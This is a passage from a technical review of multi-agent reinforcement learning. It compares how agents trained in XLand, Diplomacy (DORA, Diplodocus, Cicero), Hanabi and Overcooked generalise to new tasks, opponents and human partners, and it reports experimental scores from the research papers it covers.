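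In hide-and-seek the opponents improved and the walls moved, but the goal stayed the same. DeepMind's XLand also varied the goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. Goals combine simple relations such as holding, seeing or being near something. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent received its own goal as an input but not the other players' goals, which could conflict with its own, match it or be a mix of the two.

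Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The system therefore tried each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that moved at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. It also adjusted the thresholds for these criteria during training. In one comparison, removing this selection process lowered the agents' scores on their weaker tasks by about 65%. The system trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and also played alongside it.

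The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 test tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, and the rest turned out to be impossible even for a human. Earning some reward is a low standard, though, because an agent could do it by meeting its goal for one step out of 900.

The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and the agent could play both without having trained on either. In another task, it had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation it never met in training. It threw things around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues accept that the throwing may just have been a habit the agent falls back on when it doesn't know what to do.

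The agent failed at other hand-designed tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds had no inescapable pits. It also failed when it had to build several ramps, and when it had to lead a co-player to a particular floor. The co-player would have followed, but the agent never tried to lead it there.

Thirty minutes of further training on individual tasks raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point upper limit, and the agent learned to lead the follower. New agents with only the 30 minutes of training averaged about 9%. That comparison doesn't count the resources used in the original training, but the gain is still much larger than any in the hide-and-seek suite.

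The two projects used different networks, tasks and amounts of computing power, so comparing them doesn't prove that varied goals caused the difference. XLand's test tasks were also fairly close to its training tasks. Both used the same controls, physics and set of objects, and a new goal was usually a new combination of familiar relations.

### What later projects have measured

The most relevant later results come from agents that learn in generated worlds, but most of these agents don't compete. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a agent based on Google's Gemini model that learned to use a keyboard and mouse largely from recordings of people playing games. In Minecraft, which its training had excluded, the agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

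The agent then practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive worlds. One Gemini model set the tasks and another scored the attempts. Afterwards, the agent also scored higher on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. This is measured transfer to new surroundings, although the tasks mainly involved navigation and the scores came from Gemini. It isn't evidence that competition helps transfer. Human recordings mattered a lot, as Gemini models without the gameplay training completed at most 7% of tasks in the training games.

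*Player-1* (2026) reports that interactive learning raised one model's success rate on 300 Minecraft tasks from 10.5% to 38.3%. The evidence for *Watch Dogs 2*, a commercial game the model had never trained on, is a demonstration in which the agent walks through streets, enters a vehicle and drives.

Self-play inside learned worlds is still mostly an ambition. Guzel (2026), in *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience*, describes plans at the company Odyssey for agents to compete inside a neural network that simulates a shared world. Guzel writes that such agents "may then generalize to opponents and environments they've never seen", but gives no figures for transfer.

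In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) measured what happens when an agent moves from a learned model of a game to the real game, though the agent trained against a fixed opponent. The game was a battle between two teams of five heroes. A policy trained only in a neural model of the game won no real games. Kieto then repeatedly retrained the model on the policy's latest real games, and used real results to choose which version of the policy further training should stay close to. The new policy won 70.2% of 600 real games from one side of the map and none from the other. However, the sides are very unequal, and the opponent also loses every game from the worse side when it plays itself.

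### The environment limits what competition can teach

A stronger opponent can make a game harder only by using what the game already contains. Hiders can build a better fort, but they can't introduce a new kind of object or a pit nobody can climb out of. Baker and colleagues saw this limit when they simplified their environment. With random walls, agents reached all six stages even in one-on-one games. Without walls, games with one to three agents per team reached only four stages, and one-on-one games reached two. The researchers call the set of strategies "inherently bounded" and doubt that a seventh stage would appear without changes to the game.

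An arms race may also keep returning to the same strategies within those limits, as can happen in StarCraft. The attackers and defenders in *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) kept cycling through a few tactics, such as outflanking and spreading out. The paper treats this constant change as useful for learning, but agents can keep adapting to each other without gaining skills for a different task.

Having the right objects isn't enough either. Hide-and-seek had boxes, but the agents needed them for only one purpose. In XLand, an agent might have to fetch a cube in one game, hide it in another and keep it away from a rival in a third, which probably made it easier to learn about cubes independently of any one game.

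Designers can raise the limit by adding to the environment. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind added another system of rules to XLand and hid some of them from the players. A program can also choose the environment and the opponent together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a program that gave agents smaller mazes with denser walls as their opponents improved. But it could still choose only among the kinds of maze its generator could produce.

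A policy trained in a learned world is limited to what the neural network has captured. Kieto's model reproduced only 17% of the stuns in real games, and its heroes died far too rarely. The policy trained in it rarely used stuns to set up kills, and its heroes fought as a group only 9% of the time, compared with 54% for the opponent. The policy won mainly by pressuring towers across the map, which the model represented well.

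A learned model of a game can also contain things that the real game doesn't. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained inside a neural model of the video game *Doom* found a way to make incoming fireballs disappear. It scored well in the model, but fireballs in the real game don't disappear.

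## Diplomacy: the same algorithm with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers compare playing against new opponents with playing alongside new partners. In the full game, seven players compete for control of early twentieth-century Europe. Only one can win outright, but a player rarely gets far without help from others. A popular two-player version has the same map and rules, but nobody to cooperate with. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained one self-play algorithm on both versions. It beat top human players in the two-player game but did badly among human-like players in the full game.

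### Orders, support and scoring

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and wins by controlling 18. Each turn, all players write an order for every unit they own, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

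Support decides most fights. A unit needs one supporter to push out a single defender. The supporter may belong to a different player, so two players can take a province that neither could take alone.

In the standard game, players negotiate before they write their orders. Most AI research has used no-press Diplomacy, a version without negotiation in which players can communicate only through their moves. For example, a player might support a neighbour's unit to offer an alliance.

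Many games end in a draw. The usual scoring rule then squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of the squares. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, they score about 61%, 24% and 15%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum, and seven equally good players average 14.3% each. But any two players can both gain by lowering a third player's score, which is impossible in a two-player game.

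### How DORA chooses its orders

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that learned without human games. It has the same general design as AlphaZero, with one network that estimates the value of a position and another that proposes actions. In Diplomacy, an action is a full set of orders for a player's units. A player with 17 units and 26 possible orders for each has about 10^24 actions, so DORA can consider only a tiny sample of them.

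AlphaZero's tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, because the best action depends on what the others are choosing at that moment. DORA instead treats each turn as a separate game and looks for an approximate equilibrium. The proposal network supplies up to 50 candidate actions for each player, and the value network estimates how good the resulting position would be for each player.

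It uses regret matching. Every candidate action starts with a regret of zero. In each of 256 rounds, every player draws an action at random, favouring those with higher positive regret. Each action's regret then changes by what that action would have earned against the other players' draws, minus what the player's current mixture would have earned. Actions that would have done well become more likely in later rounds.

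During training, DORA plays the resulting strategy, apart from some random exploration, and moves on to the next turn. The value network learns to predict the equilibrium's value, and the proposal network learns to suggest the actions played in the equilibrium.

This loop can't learn an action that the proposal network never suggests. In one game, DORA, playing France, rated its position as strong. Austria had more than four million possible actions, and exactly two of them would dislodge a French army and wreck the position. Human players quickly spotted the threat, but a random sample of 1,000 actions would have less than a 1% chance of including either one.

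DORA therefore searches for new actions near good ones. It takes an action from the current equilibrium, picks a place on the map and changes the orders of the units around it. If the best of 1,000 such variants scores sufficiently higher than the equilibrium, DORA adds it to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium. This step gives DORA its full name, Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration.

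### Two players

In the two-player version, one side plays France and the other Austria. Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked player on the website webDiplomacy, played 26 counted games against DORA, with unlimited practice against it allowed beforehand. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for a raw average of 87%.

Some of that was luck, because DORA randomises its orders to avoid being predictable. After each turn, the researchers estimated how much better or worse the action DORA had drawn was than the average of those it might have drawn, given what the opponent did, and subtracted that difference from the final result. The adjusted average was 78%.

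Like KataGo, DORA could be exploited even though it had beaten the best humans. The researchers froze DORA and trained a copy of its networks purely to beat it. This exploiter won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for new actions during play. DORA was far from an equilibrium even in the game that suits self-play best. But the exploiter had advantages that the human players didn't, because it started from DORA's own networks and trained against a fixed opponent.

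### Seven players

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, the obvious comparison for the full game. SearchBot also computes an approximate equilibrium on each turn by regret matching, but its networks learned only from 46,148 online games played by people. It assumes that after the current turn everyone will play as its imitation network predicts. In 116 anonymous games against people, its average score was 26.6%, nearly twice the 14.3% of an average player, and it ranked 17th of 901 players on the site.

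The DORA researchers tested agents by placing one copy of an agent among six copies of another. They also tested a third agent, which was trained by nearly the same self-play method as DORA but started from networks that had learned from human games.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---:|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
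| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Self-play from a human start | 0.5% |
| DORA | Self-play from a human start | 2.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

An agent that is simply better than another should score above 14.3% when outnumbered and hold the other below 14.3% when it is in the majority. The agent with a human start does this against SearchBot. DORA and SearchBot each score below 14.3% when outnumbered by the other, so being in the minority is itself a disadvantage. The same is true of the two DORA runs, which used the same method and differed only in their random starting point.

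### Why the agents don't fit together

Bakhtin and colleagues explain this with orders and supports. Suppose Austria and Russia each have an army next to the same Turkish army. They win the province if either one attacks and the other supports the attack. If both attack, the three units are equally strong and nobody moves. If both support, the attacks they are supporting never happen.

Training could settle on either plan, and neither player would then gain by switching alone. An Austria that has learned to attack fails when it meets a Russia from another run that has also learned to attack. The drivers who keep to different sides of the road have the same problem, but a Diplomacy player faces it on almost every turn and also has to guess whom to ally with and where to attack.

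The scores are indirect evidence for this explanation, since nobody has shown that any of these agents reached an equilibrium of the seven-player game. DORA's 11.0% is also partly due to weak play. Seven-player games take much more computation to simulate, so the researchers used a smaller network and searched for new actions only late in training. In a separate experiment, adding that search raised an agent's score against six SearchBots from 3.5% to 8.0%, so longer training might have raised DORA's score too. But weak play doesn't explain why each DORA run did so badly among copies of the other. DORA also scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker imitator of human play, so an agent with the wrong conventions can still win if the others play badly enough.

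### Six-player poker as a counterexample

Self-play has no stronger theoretical guarantee in six-player poker than in Diplomacy, yet it worked in poker. Pluribus, the program by Brown and Sandholm, learned its basic strategy by playing against itself for eight days on a single 64-core server, which they estimated cost about $144. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better or worse one player would have done with each alternative action. It added up these differences across hands as each action's "regret" and made actions with higher regret more likely. During real games, it refined this strategy by searching ahead from the current hand.

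Two tests of Pluribus against professionals resemble the Diplomacy comparisons. When one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets), with a standard error of 2.5. When one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus, the copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Pluribus did well both as a single copy and in the majority, whereas DORA did well only in the majority.

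The likely reason is that poker players have little to coordinate on, since no action requires a matching one from another player. The copies of Pluribus also couldn't collude against the human, because Pluribus isn't given its opponents' identities and doesn't adapt to them. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a support order achieves nothing unless another unit has the matching order.

### Why starting from human play isn't enough

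Starting self-play from an imitation network is meant to give an agent human conventions. Agents trained this way did better than DORA but got worse with further training. The score of an agent that updated both of its networks fell from 20.5% against six SearchBots after 100,000 training updates to 18.6% after 300,000. The stronger version in the table avoided some of the damage by always drawing its candidate actions in training from the original imitation network, but its score still fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000.

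The human games determine only the starting point of such training. After that, the agent is rewarded for playing well with copies of itself and is not penalised for moving away from how people play.

Suppose people tend to retaliate against a neighbour who attacks them, even when they lose centres by doing so. In self-play, the agent's copies learn not to waste units on revenge. Attacking a neighbour then becomes safer, so the copies learn to attack more. Each change improves the agent's results against its copies, but the final policy would provoke human players into attacking it.

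*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) measured how closely these agents matched human play. DORA's most likely order matched the human player's only 29.1% of the time. The agent that started from human play matched 37.8% of the time, although it had kept using the imitation network to propose actions.

### Anchoring the search to human play

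Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, which applies a KL penalty like AlphaStar's while the agent is choosing its orders. Each player in the calculation tries to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(π, τ)

π is the player's policy, and τ is the anchor policy, again an imitation network. The KL term is the average of log(π(a) / τ(a)) over actions drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The size of the penalty is set by λ (lambda).

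On each turn, the method works as follows:

1. The imitation network lists up to 30 likely actions for each player and gives each a probability, τ(a).
2. Every player draws an action from its current policy.
3. For each of a player's actions, the algorithm calculates what it would have earned against the others' draws, and averages this with the earlier rounds to get Q(a).
4. The algorithm recalculates every player's policy from Q and τ, then returns to the second step.

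After many rounds, the recalculation in the last step comes close to

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and that A is worth 0.2 and B 0.3. With λ at 1, the player chooses B 11% of the time, almost the same as people. With λ at 0.1, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01, it almost always chooses B.

If A and B are worth the same, the reward cancels out and the policy equals the anchor, whatever the value of λ. So when two conventions are equally good, the player chooses between them as people do. Jacob and colleagues point out that a self-driving car needs the same ability at a four-way stop, because it has to follow the local custom rather than one it has invented.

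In Diplomacy, a small penalty made the agent stronger, even though the agent gives up some reward to resemble people. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher against six imitators than the same search without a penalty, and predicted human moves better. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much.

Planning can also improve predictions of human moves. In chess, a network trained to imitate players rated about 1,900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding a tree search that stayed close to the network's predictions raised this to 54.3%. Strong players look ahead, and a network that only copies their moves doesn't fully reproduce that.

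### One λ for everyone, or several

With a single λ, the calculation treats every player as equally human-like. If λ is high, the agent predicts that others will repeat all the imitation network's mistakes, so it may rely on mistakes that a good player won't make. If λ is low, it predicts that they will play almost perfectly and may not account for how people normally cooperate.

In the paper on human-regularised play, Bakhtin and colleagues introduced distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), which replaces the single λ with a set of values. In each round, every player draws one value from the set and uses it to calculate a policy.

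Suppose people are equally likely to choose either of two actions, but one is worse by 0.2. With λ at 0.1, the method predicts that a player will choose the worse action 12% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it predicts about two times in a billion. Drawing the two values equally often gives an average of 6%, so the agent allows for the mistake without depending on it.

The agent chooses its own action with a low λ, usually 0.0001, so it plays close to its best response. It models the other players as ranging from typical humans to near-perfect players.

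The researchers then replaced regret matching in DORA's training loop with DiL-piKL. The networks started from human play, and the anchor stayed fixed throughout training. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High drew λ from 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low from 0.0001 and 0.1. Unlike the agents without a penalty, Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training and still predicted human moves accurately.

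The training mattered more than the search. Using DiL-piKL during play gave little or no improvement over ordinary equilibrium search when the networks were trained only on human games, but it helped a great deal when they were trained by the new method. One likely reason is that the new value network had learned what a position is worth when capable, human-like players continue from it.

### The tournament with people

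Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The agents were DORA, the two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which had learned the best response it could find to players who behave exactly like the imitation network. Each agent played 50 games, always against six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the programs, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents and the country each participant played.

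| Participant | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 6 points | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The researchers warn that these error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or to separate it clearly from BRBot. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly six. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA has a standard error of five, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. Even so, DORA's 13% is close to the 14.3% expected of an average player.

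Tests among programs separated the agents more clearly. In a mixed population, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of about one point. But five of the eight other agents also used DiL-piKL, and Diplodocus had been trained for opponents of that kind, so the test probably favoured it.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and the expert who preferred Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

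The experts' comments on DORA support both explanations for its poor results. One expert wrote that it seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do and didn't account for vindictiveness. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another said that it attacked too many players at once and made avoidable blunders even when it was working alone.

### Cicero and negotiation in words

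Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, combined a language model with strategic planning to play the full game, including negotiation. Its planner used a version of piKL, so Cicero relied on human data to model how people play as well as for its language.

Fluency in English doesn't make a language model good at Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models in the game with negotiation and found that they often wasted turns by ordering units to hold. Mistral-Small gave hold orders 58.9% of the time, which fell to 40.8% when it was instructed to play more aggressively. With a still more forceful prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten.

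In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on piKL's results instead. They had DipNet, the older imitator, play games, and used piKL with DipNet as the anchor to estimate the value of DipNet's actions. The model learned to choose orders one unit at a time, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. Its score against six copies of DipNet rose from 9.9% before this training to 29.4% after it.

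In no-negotiation games among a mixed group of programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Neither searched ahead during play. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much game data as Cicero. They didn't test it against people, and its training games came from DipNet, not from self-play.

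## Hanabi and Overcooked: cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

In seven-player Diplomacy, it is hard to tell how much of an agent's poor score comes from unfamiliar conventions and how much from weak play. The card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked are simpler and separate the two causes better. In each, the players share a single score, so nobody gains by attacking or deceiving the others. Both are closed games, and only the partner changes between training and testing. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, in which agents must cooperate from the first move without having practised together or agreed on anything beforehand.

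### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A self-play agent trains with a copy of itself, so it matches its partner whichever lever it settles on. It learns to pull one of the nine levers worth 1, and chance early in training decides which. Two agents from separate training runs therefore match only 1/9 of the time and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9 lever, but self-play agents never learn to pull it because it is worth less than the others when the partner is a copy.

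Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. In other-play, the agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the copy sees the game under a random relabelling. If π is the agent's policy, φ a relabelling and J the pair's score, the agent maximises

the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

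With relabelling, an agent's "third lever" could be any of the nine for its copy, so an agent that always pulls it averages 0.11 in training, the same as it would with a stranger. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever gives the same reward. If the agent pulls that lever with probability p, its average score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest when p is 1. In 30 runs of each method, the other-play agents coordinated on the 0.9 lever with one another, while the self-play agents scored 1 in training and then failed with strangers.

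The method has two requirements. The designer must know the symmetries in advance, and the partner must have reasoned in a similar way.

### Hanabi with copies, strangers and people

Hanabi players can see their partner's cards but not their own. Each card has one of five colours and a number from 1 to 5, and the players try to lay down each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The players lose one of their three lives each time they play a card out of order, and the game ends if they lose all three.

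Hints are limited in Hanabi, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Self-play agents do this too, but the meanings they settle on are arbitrary. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that agents from separate runs scored barely above zero when paired.

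The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each player in every training game. They also tested an extra training task that encourages agents to rely on a hint's literal content by having them predict whether their own cards are playable. They trained 12 agents with each method and measured cross-play, the score when agents from separate runs play together.

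| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2, so the differences in cross-play can't be predicted from them. Shuffling the colours doesn't remove every private convention. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". That rule treats all colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't affect it.

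Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start. Cross-play within one method is therefore a much easier test than playing with people.

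A good score doesn't guarantee that people like the partner, either. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu and colleagues had people play with an other-play agent and with a hand-written, rule-based one. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average score a rule-based agent had achieved with people was 15, compared with 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live.

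### Overcooked and models of human partners

In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, whereas an opponent's mistake in chess helps the other player. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) gives an example in which an agent assumes its partner is competent and chooses a path that should earn the pair 8 points. The partner then makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

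To study this, they built a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchen layouts create different problems:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs.
- In Coordination Ring, they have to travel round a loop without blocking each other.
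- In Forced Coordination, neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 15 games between people on each layout. They trained one behavioural clone on half of the recordings and another on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning to train a "human-aware" agent with the first clone as its partner, and used the second clone to stand in for a person in tests. They compared the human-aware agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, and the first clone itself.

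The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far lower with the simulated person, where they struggled to match even the clone. The human-aware agent did much better than either with the simulated person. The simulated person's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that same simulated person scored much higher than the self-play agent.

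Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one of three agents. The human-aware agent did best on three layouts and about as well as the better of the other two agents on the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the simulated person, probably because real people adapt during a game, which the simulated person couldn't do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

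However, people couldn't correct everything. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots. It would wait for its human partner to serve soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other.

An agent can also fail by relying too closely on a model of human play. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program the first clone as its model of the partner, the program got stuck in loops when playing with the second clone. The human-aware agent may also have succeeded for another reason. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the learner to more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation but couldn't rule it out.

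### Varied partners instead of human data

If variety is what matters, artificial partners could supply it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested this with Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saved three copies of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. The different starts gave the partners different habits, and the earlier copies stood in for beginners.

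The new agent needed beginners among its training partners to do well. When it played with a simulated person, the pair delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with fully trained partners alone. With an untrained partner, the pair delivered 8.6 soups if the agent's training had included beginners and 1.0 if it hadn't.

In a study with 114 people, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a human clone, and people preferred them as partners. Like people, they used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

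So an agent can learn to cook with people without seeing any human games. But the comparison with human data was weak, because the clone was trained on half of just five recorded games per layout, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues had used.

The task may also suit this approach unusually well. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributes most failures in the original Overcooked to situations the agent never reached in training, rather than to harder coordination problems. An agent that has worked only with expert copies of itself has never met a beginner blocking its path, so training with almost any clumsy partners will help.

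Different random starts don't reliably produce every kind of partner, either. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with partners that did only part of the work. When the partner filled the pot but left the agent to start it, neither the self-play agent nor the Fictitious Co-Play agent ever started it in 50 games.

### Combining simulated and human partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, which learns to generate new partners from recorded games. One neural network compresses a recording into 16 numbers that describe the partner's style, and another uses those numbers to choose actions. Picking new numbers creates a new partner, whose style may fall between those of two existing partners. The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. To combine the two, the researchers adjusted a model of simulated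 partners with a small set of human games, then picked numbers close to those of the human players.

They tested nine agents with 80 people on Counter Circuit and on a new layout that added tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient could ruin a soup. CoMeDi and MEP, in the table, are other ways of producing varied simulated partners.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Layout with tomatoes |
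|---|---:|---:|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 34 |
| Fictitious Co-Play with GAMMA | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 27 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 72 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 64 |
| MEP with GAMMA | 81 | 88 |
| Human clone | 54 | 85 |
| Human games with GAMMA | 60 | 78 |
| MEP and human games with GAMMA | 91 | 93 |

Here the agent trained with a human clone scored more than twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play on both layouts, the reverse of the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents where Strouse and colleagues had used 32, so their version may understate how well the method works. Still, whether training with human data beats training with varied simulated partners evidently depends on the layout and on the quality of the data and the partners.

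Combining the two gave the highest score on both layouts. On Counter Circuit it was 20% above the best method without GAMMA. On the tomato layout it was 9% above, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. (The paper's text claims gains of 60% and 43%, which don't match its own table.)

The CoMeDi results show a limit of generated partners. None of the CoMeDi agents had learned to make tomato soup, so GAMMA had no example of it to learn from and improved the score only from 27 to 35.

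The most recent work varies the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with them as partners across many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner. Playing with 73 people on two of the standard layouts, it scored higher than agents trained with five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, although it had never trained on those layouts and most of the others had.

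This is strong evidence that an agent can do without training on human games in Overcooked. It doesn't rule out that human games would help, because the study with people included neither GAMMA nor an agent trained with a human clone. Varying the kitchens alone wasn't enough. In a simpler game where two agents had to meet at one of two places, agents trained by self-play across many layouts scored about half as much as the new method when both the partner and the layout were unfamiliar.

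### Where variety is not enough

Training with varied partners wouldn't solve the lever game. If an agent trains with 32 fully trained self-play partners, each partner pulls one of the nine levers worth 1 rather than the one worth 0.9. The agent does best in training by pulling the lever most common among them, but with a new partner it again averages about 0.11. If the pair played repeatedly, the agent could watch which lever its partner pulled and copy it from the second round on.

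Overcooked resembles the repeated version. A cook can see which pot the partner is using and respond within seconds, losing little. In Hanabi, an agent may not discover that it misunderstood a hint until it loses one of the team's three lives. Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents in Hanabi too, but this didn't produce good cross-play.

The number of possible conventions also matters. Even 32 partners would cover less than 0.5% of the 6,840 languages that Lerer and Peysakhovich's speakers and listeners could use. A human language has far more alternatives, so an agent has to learn it from human examples.

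Even agents that share a language may not share the convention they need. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the score, or let Bob see the animal, which takes away 5 points. Without an agreed code, guessing from the light earns nothing on average, so Alice should show Bob the animal and secure a total of 5. But Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog. Instructing models to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game, but made them too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention.

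Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got much better results from newer models by having them write and revise programs to play games. The models tested each program only with a copy of itself, but were told to make it work with independently written partners. On six layouts of OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 generated separately averaged between 130 and 218 points when playing together. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged between 1 and 46, though they also scored poorly with copies of themselves.

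Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi experiment shows what an explicit convention adds. The H-Group conventions are published rules for interpreting hints, followed by some Hanabi players and by a program called Will-Hanabi. The researchers gave the conventions to some of the models, then tested their programs with Will-Hanabi and with bots trained on human games. The neural agent in the first row trained by self-play with a bonus for varied actions.

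| Agent | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural self-play agent | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Fable 5.1's program | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
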